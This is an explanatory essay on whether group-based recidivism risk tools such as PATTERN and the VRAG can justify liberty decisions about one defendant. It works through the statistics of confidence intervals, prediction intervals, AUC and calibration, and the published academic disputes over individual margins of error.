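# Individualised justice and group-based prediction: can a risk tool justify a decision about one defendant?

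## What risk tools report and what the objection says

A recidivism risk tool, also called an actuarial risk assessment instrument, is a fixed statistical procedure that turns facts about a person into a score for how likely they are to offend again. Recidivism means committing a new offence within a set period after release or sentence. Many offences never come to light, so researchers count new arrests, convictions or returns to prison. Judges in many American states see these scores when they decide on bail or a sentence, parole boards see them when they consider early release, and prisons use them to decide which incentives a prisoner can earn.

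The scores are based on the records of other people. A long-running objection holds that a figure describing a group therefore cannot justify what a court does to one defendant. Two other objections usually accompany this one. Some critics hold that people deserve punishment only for what they have done, and some hold that the tools discriminate, above all against the poor. Both objections would still apply even if a tool could forecast every person's future without error, so the objection about groups and individuals needs to be examined separately.

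### From recorded traits to a group rate

Take an invented man, Owen Pratt, aged 29, whom a federal court has sentenced to prison for fraud. The US federal prison system scores its sentenced prisoners with PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. PATTERN has separate scales for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. Each scale covers fifteen recorded facts and gives every possible answer a fixed number of points. On the men's general scale, eight of Pratt's answers are worth nothing: he has never tried to escape, for instance, and his current offence was not violent. The other seven are these:

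| Recorded fact about Pratt | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 26 to 29 | 28 |
| Criminal history of 4 to 6 points (a federal tally of past sentences) | 16 |
| One minor act of violence, 5 to 10 years ago | 3 |
| High school diploma | −2 |
| One disciplinary report in prison | 1 |
| Last disciplinary report 7 to 12 months ago | 1 |
| One approved programme completed | −3 |
| **Total** | **44** |

A score from 40 to 54 puts a man in the medium category. The other categories are minimum (up to 5), low (6 to 39) and high (55 and over).

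The points themselves come from past prisoners. Developers take a large set of people whose later record they already know and fit a regression, an equation that estimates how strongly each recorded fact goes with reoffending when the other facts stay the same. Then they turn the weights into whole numbers that anyone can add up. Starr (2014), in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, notes how much this simplifies. The points are rough roundings of the regression's weights, and the underlying models generally leave out interactions between traits, so a trait adds the same amount whoever has it. If a tool counts sex, being male raises the score in every case, including any kind of case in which men and women reoffend equally often. (PATTERN's separate scales go some way around this.)

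The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) calculated a recidivism rate for each risk category, using 35,136 men who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. It counted as a recidivist anyone who was arrested again within three years, except for most traffic offences, or who returned to federal custody. Based on the men's last score before release, the rates were 9.6% for the minimum category, 31.4% for low, 58.9% for medium and 77.5% for high. The medium category held roughly 8,600 men, of whom about 5,000 were recidivists and about 3,500 were not.

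The one statistical fact PATTERN supplies about Pratt is that he belongs to a category in which 59% of earlier members reoffended. This is a group rate, the share of people in a given score category who reoffended. When an official uses it as an estimate for Pratt, it becomes his individualised risk, meaning the group rate of people who share his recorded traits, applied to him. Critics of the tools usually have in mind his individual risk, the probability that belongs to him alone. Pratt might have a job waiting with a cousin, or a grudge he means to settle, and the form has no place to record either. His individual risk might then be 20% or 90% while his score stayed at 44. Whether any such probability exists is disputed.

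The category is coarser than the score it is based on. A man with 40 points and a man with 54 are both given the rate of 58.9%, though the second presumably comes from a group that reoffends more. Small changes in the record can also change a person's reported rate a great deal. At Pratt's first reassessment after his thirtieth birthday, his points for age drop from 28 to 21 and his total drops to 37. With nothing else altered, he becomes a low-risk prisoner whose group reoffends at 31.4%. His score for violent recidivism also falls, from 27 to 23, which moves him from medium to low on that scale.

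Those labels affect how soon prisoners can leave prison. Prisoners with eligible offences earn ten days of credit towards earlier release for every thirty days of successful participation in programmes. Those at minimum or low risk earn five more days if their level does not rise over two consecutive assessments, according to the National Institute of Justice. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden before their credits count, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the auditing office of Congress.

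People who work with risk scores do not always remember that the scores describe groups. Starr cites interviews by Kelly Hannah-Moffat with lawyers and probation officers in Canada, where risk tools are common. Despite training in how to interpret the scores, they tended to move from "this person shares traits with a high-risk group" to "this person is a high-risk offender". The second statement sounds like a finding about the person's character, which the arithmetic behind the score does not support.

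### The main tools and the decisions they inform

Risk tools differ mostly in the information they require. Static-99, which scores men convicted of sexual offences, needs little beyond age, past record and a few facts about victims, all of which an official can copy from a file. Its promoters, whom Starr quotes, describe it as the most widely used instrument of its kind in the world. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) requires much more. The most heavily weighted of its twelve items is itself a twenty-item assessment of traits such as callousness, lying and impulsivity. In the study that Starr discusses, clinicians made that assessment of patients in Canadian psychiatric care whom they knew well.

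The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a commercial product, combines criminal history with an evaluator's judgments about work, family, friends, leisure and attitudes, and it raises the score of people whose parents had criminal records. Starr found it the most popular choice among states without a tool of their own, although its manual says it "was never designed to assist in establishing a just penalty". COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), also commercial, covers similar topics, including high school grades, the convictions of relatives, neighbourhood crime and the prospect of finding work above the minimum wage. Karp's (2023) law review survey of selected instruments covers both tools and the Ohio Risk Assessment System, whose derivatives other jurisdictions have adopted.

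Even when a risk tool requires a subtle judgment, such as a clinician's assessment of callousness, the answer becomes a number that is added to a total. That total corresponds to the rate at which earlier people with similar totals reoffended.

Risk tools have spread most widely in bail decisions. The undated web survey *National Landscape* found pretrial tools in at least one county in almost every US state. Its companion page, *National Tools*, lists the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in five states and a further 59 counties, and the Ohio system's pretrial version in five states and 48 counties. It lists COMPAS, the best-known tool in the public debate, in only 11 counties.

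Starr counted at least twenty states whose courts used risk tools in sentencing, in some or all cases, by 2014. Virginia began in 1994, and has used its tool chiefly to identify the lowest-risk quarter of drug and property offenders who would otherwise go to prison, so that judges can consider another sanction. However, the law review article *Judging Risk* reports that judges' use of the Virginia tool varies greatly, and that judges are divided over risk assessment.

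Parole boards have the longest experience with prediction by formula, and they still use it. A 2024 Nebraska law ordered a study of the tools used by the state's prisons, parole board and probation service, and Welch (2025) carried it out for the corrections department in *Risk Assessment Study*. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*, a policy of 7 May 2026, makes PATTERN the standard measure for sentenced prisoners and requires staff to reassess them at regular reviews. The version in use, 1.3, dates from May 2022, according to GAO.

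### Starr and Holder

The best-known academic version of the objection comes from Sonja Starr, then a law professor at the University of Michigan, who wrote that the tools "provide nothing close to precise predictions of individual recidivism risk". Starr allowed that the models may estimate a group's average rate reasonably well, but argued that members of a group differ from one another far more than group averages differ from each other, and that the recorded traits leave most of that variation unexplained. Starr supported the statistical part of the argument with a worked comparison of the heights of men and women.

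Starr's target was narrower than the quotation suggests. Starr opposes using demographic, socio-economic, family and neighbourhood variables to decide whether and for how long someone goes to prison, and applies nearly the same reasoning to parole. Missouri's scale shows why these variables worried Starr. It ran from −8 (poor) to 7 (good), and an unemployed person who had left high school early scored three points worse than an employed graduate. A previous prison term lowered the score by only one point, and the seriousness of the current crime did not affect it.

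Starr nonetheless "strongly" endorsed informing sentencing with data and did not argue that judges should stop predicting. She suggested tools built only on crime and criminal history as a less discriminatory alternative. The article's point about precision is one step in a constitutional argument that a state needs a strong justification for treating people differently by sex or poverty, which imprecise forecasts don't provide.

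On 1 August 2014, a year after launching a programme to cut long federal sentences for minor drug crimes, US Attorney General Eric Holder told the annual meeting of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers that "equal justice can only mean individualized justice" (Holder 2014, *Attorney General Eric Holder Speaks at the National Association of Criminal Defense*). He said sentences should fit each defendant's conduct and the particular crime. He feared that basing them on education, neighbourhood or socio-economic background would deepen existing disparities, and he objected to punishing anyone for a crime that had not taken place.

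In the same speech, Holder said risk assessments had "successfully aided" parole boards for years. He praised the use of data to match prisoners with programmes, to warn probation officers early when someone strays from a release plan, and to let federal inmates work towards a shorter sentence by lowering their risk scores. Even for sentencing, he asked for study and thought some blend of approaches might be best. CBS News' *Holder*, a report on the speech, quoted the lines about facts and future crimes but omitted the praise for parole boards' use of the tools.

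The speech drew on a letter of 29 July 2014 to the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal sentencing guidelines. The Department of Justice (2017) released the letter three years later in answer to a freedom of information request. According to the letter, federal parole authorities once used a statistical tool, the Salient Factor Score, to judge when it was safe to release prisoners, and Congress passed the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 partly to tie prison terms more closely to the crime. By 2014 several states were reintroducing prediction, and bills before Congress would have made the time federal prisoners serve depend on a tool that did not yet exist.

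The department welcomed risk tools in re-entry work, which prepares and supervises people returning from prison, but argued against using them to set prison terms. It said the tools rely more on static facts about a person's past and background than on the crime, and that they would do the most harm to offenders from poor communities. It also said they would make punishment less certain, which weakens deterrence. It asked the commission to study the tools and then issue a policy statement on their proper role.

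None of the three reasons concerns precision, and Holder's speech does not call the forecasts inaccurate. The letter describes statistical models as more accurate and more consistent than unaided human decisions, "and thus fairer". There is a slight tension between the letter and the speech, because the letter raises concerns about letting scores govern time served, while Holder, three days later, favoured letting inmates earn earlier release through lower scores. Congress settled the matter for federal prisoners with the First Step Act of 2018, which led to PATTERN and the credits that depend on it.

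### The argument in four premises

People often cite Starr and Holder together, as if they made one case. Starr supplies a claim about what the tools can predict, and Holder a claim about what a sentence may rest on. The general objection joins the two and extends them to every decision that costs a person liberty, which is further than either went:

1. A risk tool reports a group rate.
2. A group rate gives no precise estimate for this defendant.
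3. A decision that costs a person liberty needs such an estimate, or else must rest on that person's own conduct.
4. Some available way of deciding avoids the defect.

Conclusion: risk tools cannot justify decisions that cost a person liberty.

Premise 1 is common ground. The makers of the tools accept it, and Pratt's 59% shows what it amounts to.

Premise 2 depends on what "precise" means, and a critic may be making any of three separate claims. The first is that the tools sort people poorly, so that many in the high category never reoffend and many in the low category do. The second is that the margin of error around a figure becomes enormous when the figure is applied to one person. The third is that Pratt has a true probability of his own, which could be far from 59%. Follow-up studies can settle how well a tool sorts people, but not whether Pratt has such a probability.

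Premise 3 can support the conclusion in two ways, and premise 2 plays a very different role in each. If loss of liberty requires a precise estimate, the argument depends on whether the tools can provide one, and on why a well-founded but uncertain probability should not be enough. If loss of liberty must rest on the person's own conduct, precision is irrelevant, because even a flawless forecast of Pratt's next crime would not be something Pratt had done. Holder's words about sentencing rely on this second requirement, so they are hard to reconcile with approval of risk scores for parole. A parole board that refuses release because of a score is keeping someone in prison on account of a crime that has not happened.

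Premise 4 is the one critics most often leave unstated, but the argument needs it. A court has to decide whether the accused person waits for trial at home or in a cell. If a judge working without a tool also reasons from past defendants who seemed similar, the judge's forecast has the same defect, though it is less visible, and the objection is no reason to prefer that forecast.

The alternatives that critics propose do not clearly avoid the objection. Starr argued that no persuasive evidence shows the tools outperforming judges, which the Justice Department flatly contradicted in its letter. Starr also suggested a formula limited to the crime and criminal history, which would remove the variables that trouble Starr most but would still produce a group rate. Sentencing for past conduct alone, with no forecast, does avoid the objection. But it offers little help with bail, where the accused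 is still legally innocent and the decision depends largely on what they will do before trial.

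## Estimating a group's average and forecasting one person

Starr begins the argument for the second premise, that a group rate gives no precise estimate for one defendant, with an example about height. Starr accepts that a group's average has some bearing on its members. The dispute is over how much anyone can infer from it about the next member.

### Two ranges from one sample

Starr simulated a population in which men averaged 70 inches tall and women 65. Heights followed a bell curve around each average, with standard deviations of 3 inches for men and 2.5 for women. (The standard deviation measures how far people typically are from the average. In a bell curve, about 95% of people fall within two standard deviations of the average.) Starr then drew random samples of 20, 200 and 400 people, as a researcher who did not know the true averages would, and calculated two ranges from each sample.

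The confidence interval is a range for the group's average. Samples vary by luck of the draw, and the interval allows for that: a 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true average in about 95 samples out of 100. The prediction interval, which Starr calls an individual forecast interval, is a range for the next single observation, in this case the height of the next woman the researcher happens to meet. These were the results for women, in inches:

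| People in the sample | Women's average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64.8 | 63.2 to 66.4 | 59.4 to 70.1 |
| 200 | 64.6 | 64.0 to 65.1 | 59.0 to 70.1 |
| 400 | 64.9 | 64.5 to 65.3 | 59.5 to 70.3 |

Increasing the sample twentyfold, to 400 women, narrowed the range for the average from 3.2 inches to 0.8, but the range for the next woman stayed at almost 11 inches. The narrower range would be a poor forecast of one woman's height, since only 13.5% of the women in the larger sample were between 64.5 and 65.3 inches tall.

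The textbook formulas explain the difference. Write *m* for the average height in the sample, *s* for the standard deviation and *n* for the number of women measured. Then, roughly:

- range for the average: *m* ± 1.96 × *s* × √(1/*n*)
- range for the next woman: *m* ± 1.96 × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

With very small samples the 1.96 should be a little larger. In the formula for the average, the whole margin shrinks as *n* grows, and measuring four times as many women halves it. The formula for the next woman has an extra 1 under the root, which represents the differences between women, and measuring more of them does not remove it. The root is 1.05 with 10 women and 1.002 with 200, and it never falls below 1. If Starr had measured every woman in the simulated population, the estimated average would have been exactly 65 inches, but the forecast for the next woman would still have run from about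 60 to 70 inches.

### When the outcome is yes or no

Owen Pratt, the invented prisoner whose 44 points put him in PATTERN's medium category, belongs to a group of roughly 8,600 men, 58.9% of whom reoffended within three years. For a rate *p* in a group of *n* people, the usual 95% confidence interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 57.9% to 59.9% here. That is a very good estimate of the group rate, at least for men like those released in that year.

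Starr worried that judges would misread such a figure. A judge who reads that a defendant's probability of reoffending is 30%, with a confidence interval of 25% to 35%, may well think the court knows this defendant's probability to within five points, when it has only a good estimate of a group's average. In two experiments described in *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020), participants who saw confidence intervals for a treatment's effect overestimated the effect and were willing to pay more for the treatment, compared with participants who saw prediction intervals. The participants were not judges and the task had nothing to do with crime, but they made the mistake Starr described.

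Giving judges the prediction interval instead would not be useful, because the outcome is yes or no. Three years after release, the researchers will record Pratt as a recidivist (1) or a non-recidivist (0). If his probability of recidivism is 59%, a range containing only 1 would miss his result 41% of the time, and a range containing only 0 would miss it 59% of the time. A range with a 95% chance of containing his result therefore has to include both values. The same holds for any probability between 5% and 95%.

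All four group rates on PATTERN's general scale for men lie between those limits, so the prediction interval for one man is 0 to 1 in every category. The interval narrows only when the group's rate is close to 0% or 100%. On the violent scale, 1.5% of the men in the minimum category were later arrested for violence, so the 95% prediction interval for one of those men contains only 0.

Starr takes this result from Karl Hanson and Philip Howard, who argued in a 2010 article that individual intervals cannot show how accurate a risk assessment is. They imagined a test that sorts offenders without error into a group with a 94% chance of reoffending and a group with a 6% chance. Prison officials would welcome such a test, yet the interval for every person tested would be 0 to 1, the same as for a tool that sorted people by coin toss. Hanson and Howard added that the result also holds without a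 formula. A psychologist who calls a patient "low risk" after an interview faces the same 0-to-1 range, unless "low" means a chance below 5%.

Starr accepts all of this, and says that the range reflects the yes/no outcome and the difficulty of the task, not bad design. The same thing happens when height is turned into a yes/no question. In Starr's sample of 400, 82.5% of the men and 17.5% of the women were taller than average, but the 95% range for whether any one of them was tall still ran from 0 to 1. Stephen Hart, Christine Michie and David Cooke had earlier published individual intervals that stopped somewhat short of 0 and 1, and these were also disputed.

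The contrast between the two intervals therefore cannot distinguish a good risk tool from a worthless one, however damaging it looks in the height example. Starr's argument has to rely on some other measure.

### Measuring how well a tool ranks people

The share of correct predictions is a misleading measure of a tool when the outcome is rare. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, points out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but is useless. Researchers therefore mostly report the AUC, or area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen recidivist had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-recidivist.

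In a hypothetical group of six released men, the three who reoffended had scores of 61, 44 and 30, and the three who did not had scores of 48, 25 and 12. Pairing each recidivist with each non-recidivist makes nine pairs. The man with 61 outscores all three non-recidivists, and the men with 44 and 30 each outscore two. The recidivist has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Ranking the men at random would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

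In 2014, the best published AUCs for recidivism tools that Starr could find were around 0.75, from rich models that included detailed psychological assessments. Many studies reported figures closer to 0.65. Starr got 0.825 by using sex alone to guess who in a sample of 400 was above average height. This AUC can be worked out by comparing random pairs of one tall and one short person, assuming the sample held about equal numbers of men and women. In about 68% of pairs, the tall person is a man and the short one a woman, so the guess ranks them correctly. In about 29%, both are the same sex, which is a tie and counts as half. In the remaining 3%, the guess ranks them the wrong way round.

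Starr's second comparison used the correlation between predicted probability and actual outcome, which is 0 for a useless tool and 1 for a perfect one. The highest correlation in a well-known meta-analysis from the 1990s was 0.35, for the LSI-R, compared with 0.65 for guessing tallness from sex. The square of a correlation is roughly the share of the variation between people that it accounts for, about 12% for the LSI-R and 42% for sex as a predictor of tallness. This is the best support for Starr's claim that the recorded traits leave most of the variation unexplained.

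The comparison slightly understates the tools' accuracy. A tape measure records everyone's height, but arrest records miss many offences, so some people whom a follow-up study counts as wrongly scored had reoffended without being arrested. Even so, the gap is large, and Starr concluded that the tools do considerably better than chance, but not well enough to meet the constitutional standard.

### The figures since 2014

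PATTERN's results are somewhat better than the best Starr found. For people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, the National Institute of Justice calculated these AUCs for reoffending within three years:

| PATTERN scale | First assessment in prison | Last assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 0.739 | 0.775 |
| Men, violent | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Women, general | 0.747 | 0.776 |
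| Women, violent | 0.717 | 0.745 |

PATTERN achieves this using facts that staff can copy from a file, without a psychologist. But its higher figures depend partly on what happened in prison, such as disciplinary reports and completed programmes. A judge has no such information at sentencing, so the column for the first assessment better indicates how well a similar tool could perform there.

The same version of PATTERN had done slightly better on earlier groups of prisoners, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79 according to the Justice Department's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*. Federal law requires a revalidation every year, but in January 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons website listed no report on PATTERN's accuracy later than August 2024.

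Other tools still perform about as well as Starr reported. *Man and machine* cites a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of nine tools used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. The most extreme results came from small studies, and in studies of more than 500 people the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Results for particular groups can be weak. In *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*, a study of women imprisoned in Australia for serious violent offences, the short screening version of the LSI-R scored between 0.61 and 0.71 for violent recidivism, depending on the length of the follow-up. The law professor Christopher Slobogin (2026) reports similar figures in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, with most techniques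 above 0.6 and very few above 0.75.

Newer tools use machine learning, in which a program searches the data for patterns that a simple points system would miss. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies of such models and found AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. An AUC of 0.99 would overturn Starr's argument about accuracy if it held up in use, but there is little reason to expect that. They rated 31 of the studies at high risk of bias, and only three had tested a model on people from a different place or period. Half of the models used data with fewer than ten violent people for each trait considered, which makes it easy for a program to learn the quirks of its sample instead of general patterns. Officials use few such models. *Man and machine* found one machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

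A good AUC also does not show how often a "high risk" label is right, because the AUC measures only how well the tool ranks people by risk. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives approximate figures for a tool with an AUC of 0.70. If half of the people assessed reoffend, about 70% of those the tool flags will reoffend. That share falls to about 25% if 10% of the people assessed reoffend, and to about 10% if 3% do.

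PATTERN's general and violent recidivism scales for men have almost identical AUCs, 0.775 and 0.770, but the outcomes they predict are not equally common. Over three years, 46.8% of the men reoffended in some way, while 18.9% had a new arrest for violence. Of the men rated medium or high risk on the general scale, 68% reoffended. Of those rated medium or high on the violent scale, 32% were later arrested for violence, so the label was wrong for about two in three. Of all the men with no arrest for violence, 38% had been rated medium or high on that scale.

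An official relying on Pratt's 59% needs to know whether the figure is calibrated, meaning that about 59 of every 100 men given it reoffend. *Man and machine* found that very few validation studies report any measure of calibration, and Kozhevnikova and colleagues found such a measure in only eight of their 38. PATTERN's reviewers do publish the reoffending rate for each risk category. They also found that, on the general scales, Black, Hispanic and Asian people reoffended less often than white people with the same score. A single rate for the whole category is therefore too high for some people in it.

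### How practitioners read the scores

Starr feared that judges and prosecutors would lose sight of the difference between a group's rate and a forecast for one person. The main evidence comes from *Actuarial Sentencing* (2013), by the Canadian sociologist Kelly Hannah-Moffat. The paper draws on interviews with 127 practitioners, including prosecutors, defence lawyers, probation officers, prison staff, and people who develop the tools or train others to use them. Starr cited these interviews to show how people come to treat a group score as a judgement about one person. In Hannah-Moffat's words, "potential risk is translated into administrative certainty". A court that reads a pre-sentence report this way may assume that the offender is more dangerous than others and pass a heavier sentence.

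*Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2014; first published in print in 2009) analysed 71 interviews with criminal justice professionals. It found that many welcomed risk tools, partly because a standard procedure is easier to defend in public, but still trusted their own experience. Some used their discretion to soften results that they thought discriminatory. Because interviews like these record how people talk about scores, they can't establish how often a misreading changed a sentence.

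### The group rate, the outcome and the person's probability

A statement such as "the tool is imprecise about Pratt" could refer to any of three things. One is the group rate. More data makes the estimate of this rate more precise, and for PATTERN's medium category the margin of error is already about one percentage point.

Another question is what Pratt will do. Starr is clearly right that no current tool can answer it with anything close to certainty. Because of this uncertainty, Slobogin would bar experts from asserting that a particular defendant will or will not reoffend, although he thinks courts should hear evidence based on groups.

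A narrow confidence interval does not mean that the tool has accurately estimated Pratt's own probability of reoffending, if he has one. Hanson and Howard give the example of a bin of coins from two faulty machines, one making coins that land heads 60% of the time and the other 40%. A tester who flips 10,000 coins from the bin will get close to 50% heads, with a margin of about one percentage point either way, but that estimate will be wrong for every coin. PATTERN's medium category might be similar, with some men at 80% and others at 30%. An individual's estimated risk can also depend on the statistical model. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) examined how the same patient's estimated risk varied across 59,400 models for judging whether a tumour is malignant.

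Starr's wording moves between a person's probability of reoffending and whether that person actually reoffends. The article describes the tools as imprecise about "individual recidivism risk", which is a probability, but the prediction interval and the AUC both measure success at forecasting outcomes. A tool can estimate every probability exactly and still forecast outcomes imperfectly. Suppose 100 offenders each have a 75% chance of reoffending, another 100 each have a 25% chance, and a tool estimates all these chances exactly. About 75 of the first group and 25 of the second will reoffend, and the tool's AUC will be 0.75, the same as that of the best tools Starr found. An AUC of 0.75 could therefore come from a tool that estimates individual risks poorly, or from one that estimates them exactly for people whose outcomes are still uncertain.

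## The dispute over margins of error for individuals

The 0-to-1 range applies to nearly every yes/no forecast, so it is not evidence about any particular tool. The best-known figures behind the objection look more like measurements. In *Precision of actuarial risk assessment instruments*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) used the published results of the VRAG and Static-99 to calculate two margins of error for every score category, one for the group and one for a single person in it. The group ranges were between 8 and 30 percentage points wide, and the individual ranges were between 79 and 89 points wide. Hart and his colleagues concluded that errors of this size made the results "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

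The forensic psychologists Stephen Hart and David Cooke and the statistician Christine Michie were worried partly about the practical uses of such tools. In England and Wales, the tools could be used to help decide whether to detain someone indefinitely as a dangerous person with a severe personality disorder. In the United States, expert witnesses used them in hearings on whether to confine sex offenders after their sentences, and in death penalty cases.

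### One formula, two sample sizes

Hart and colleagues imagined a man called Jones, whose score falls in a category where 52% of earlier people committed violence during the follow-up. An evaluator concludes that Jones's risk is similar to theirs. To put one number on the error in the 52% and another on the error in the conclusion about Jones, they used a formula for the confidence interval of a proportion that the statistician E. B. Wilson published in 1927:

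(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of people who reoffended, *n* is the number of people followed up, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Wilson's formula works better for small groups than the usual one. For example, none of the 11 people in the lowest VRAG category was violent again. The usual formula would give a range of 0% to 0%, which implies no uncertainty, while Wilson's gives 0% to 26%.

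The VRAG figures come from 618 patients released from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, of whom 192 committed further violence during a follow-up of up to ten years. In category 5, the largest, 41 of 116 people did so, which makes *p* about 0.35. The formula then gives:

- with *n* = 116: (0.370 ± 0.089) ÷ 1.033, or 27% to 44%
- with *n* = 1: (2.271 ± 2.136) ÷ 4.842, or 3% to 91%

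Hart and colleagues offered the top line as the margin of error for the group and the bottom line as the margin for one of its members. They did the same for every category:

| VRAG category | People | Violent again | 95% range for the group | 95% range with *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 (0%) | 0–26% | 0–79% |
| 2 | 71 | 6 (8%) | 4–17% | 0–82% |
| 3 | 101 | 12 (12%) | 7–20% | 0–84% |
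| 4 | 111 | 19 (17%) | 11–25% | 1–86% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 (35%) | 27–44% | 3–91% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 (44%) | 34–54% | 4–93% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 (55%) | 44–66% | 7–96% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 (76%) | 58–88% | 12–99% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 70–100% | 21–100% |

The ranges in the last column overlap so much that no category is distinct from the others. The results for Static-99, from 1,086 men followed for 15 years, were much the same. Hart and colleagues advised professionals to use such tools with extreme caution, if at all. They thought the tools acceptable for low-stakes decisions, such as how often a patient should visit a clinic. They also rejected the common compromise of letting a clinician adjust the score, because they knew of no evidence that this improves predictions.

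They admitted that putting 1 in place of *n* was an "ad hoc" procedure. They thought the proper method was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes/no outcome from a person's scores, but the developers of the two tools had not used it. When they tried their ad hoc procedure on data of their own, it gave results similar to logistic regression.

### What the formula does when *n* is 1

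Within months, Mossman, a psychiatrist, and Sellke, a statistician, objected in *Avoiding errors about ‘margins of error’* (2007). They pointed out that the 35% for category 5 came from 116 people, so *n* in the formula has to be 116. With *n* set to 1, they wrote, the formulae "just don't mean anything".

Imrey and Dawid (2014) work this out in more detail in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. Changing *n* cannot change what a confidence interval estimates. Following up fewer people would give a less precise estimate of the rate in category 5, but it would not turn that estimate into one of a single member's own risk. At best, the range of 3% to 91% shows how precisely researchers could estimate the rate for category 5 if they had followed up only one person in it.

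Even as an answer to that question, the range is wrong, because following up one person would give a *p* of 0 or 1, not 0.35. Wilson's formula could then give only two ranges: 0% to 79% if the person did not reoffend, and 21% to 100% if they did. Imrey and Dawid noted that these ranges fail too. If the true rate is 20%, the lower range contains it and the upper range just misses it. Since 80% of people in such a group do not reoffend, the method captures the true rate 80% of the time, although a 95% interval should do so 95% of the time.

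The formula also explains why the individual ranges are so similar. Wilson's method pulls every estimate towards 50%, by about as much as adding four imaginary people to the sample, two of whom reoffend. This makes little difference in a group of 116, but when *n* = 1 the imaginary people are four-fifths of the total. The width of the range must then lie between 79 and 89 points whatever the data, and those are the smallest and largest widths in the VRAG table. Everyone in category 9 was violent again and nobody in category 1 was, which is as far apart as two groups can be, yet their ranges with *n* = 1 overlap from 21% to 79%, so by this standard no tool could ever tell two people apart.

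More data would not help either. Owen Pratt's 58.9% comes from roughly 8,600 men, but with *n* = 1 the formula gives a range of 7% to 96%, and it would give the same range if the figure came from 86 men or 8 million. Hart and colleagues advised developers to put many more people in each category and to look for categories with rates below 10% or above 90%, so that the tools might yield useful estimates for individuals. But with *n* = 1, the range is 0% to 83% for a rate of 10% and 17% to 100% for a rate of 90%, so a tool that followed this advice would still fail their test.

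They illustrated the method with a card game in which a player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond. Over 10,000 deals, the player can expect to win between 74% and 76% of the time. For a single deal, they gave a probability of 75% with a range of 12% to 99%. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, objected that the probability is exactly 75%, because three-quarters of the cards in a pack are not diamonds. The player should not feel sure of winning the next deal, but only because a 75% chance of winning leaves a 25% chance of losing. The formula gives 12% to 99% because it leaves out the known make-up of the pack and treats the 75% as an estimate from a single draw, even though a single card cannot be one-quarter diamond. It leaves out the record of the 116 people in category 5 in the same way.

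The card game also shows that it is unclear what the individual range is supposed to contain. Hart and colleagues interpreted it as a range for the probability that a person will reoffend. Elsewhere in the article, they wrote that the margin of error for an individual is uncertainty about whether the person will be violent, and they dismissed the idea of a personal propensity to violence as "a sort of metaphysical abstraction". If people have no such propensity, there is nothing for the range to estimate. If the range is instead meant to describe what a person does, the outcome is 0 or 1, and the intermediate values in the table make no sense. Mossman and Sellke asked what "individual risk" could mean when an evaluator knows only which risk group someone belongs to.

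### The answers to the critics

In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) wrote that they had to "plead guilty" to some of the charges, but that they had acted under duress, because the developers' choice of methods had left them no proper way to calculate individual margins. They still considered their conclusion sound, because anyone who rejected their large margins would have to accept that the margins were unknown or impossible to calculate, and a professional could not responsibly use such a test in court.

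This argument is better than the formula, and part of it is right. A range for a group's average may not include any single member's risk, as with the bin of coins from two machines. Hart and colleagues pointed out that even the people who build the tools don't believe everyone in a category has the same risk.

But the argument also applies to a psychologist's interview and a judge's impression, which do not come with a margin of error for the individual either. Researchers observe only one outcome for each released person, reoffending or not, which is too little to reveal that person's individual risk. Imrey and Dawid concluded that if courts require narrow statistical ranges for truly individual risks, they will have to abandon every form of risk assessment, because no method can supply such ranges.

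Harris, Rice and Quinsey (2008), who had a stake in the answer because they had developed the VRAG, considered the practical effect of the advice in *Shall evidence-based risk assessment be abandoned?* They asked what a clinician should do when considering the release of a patient with a violent past. Someone has to decide, and they argued that setting aside the most accurate method available would make decisions less accurate, which over many cases would harm victims, restrict patients unnecessarily, or both. They cited more than 40 evaluations of the VRAG and a related tool for sex offenders, covering about 8,000 people in seven countries, in which the scores predicted violence well.

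They also proposed a different measure of precision for individuals, the standard error of measurement, which shows how much a person's score is likely to vary from one assessment to another. For the VRAG, they put the chance of placing someone more than one category away from the correct one at under 5%. This is a reason to trust that a patient placed in category 5 belongs there or in a neighbouring category, but it does not show how far the patient's own risk might be from 35%.

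Hart, Michie and Cooke replied that accuracy in the individual case depends on how precise the group figures are. They also discussed a review their critics had cited, in which William Grove and Paul Meehl compared formulas with clinical judgment. Formulas did better in about 45% of the studies, and clinicians did as well or better in the rest. Hart, Michie and Cooke compared relying on a formula to betting heavily on a coin toss.

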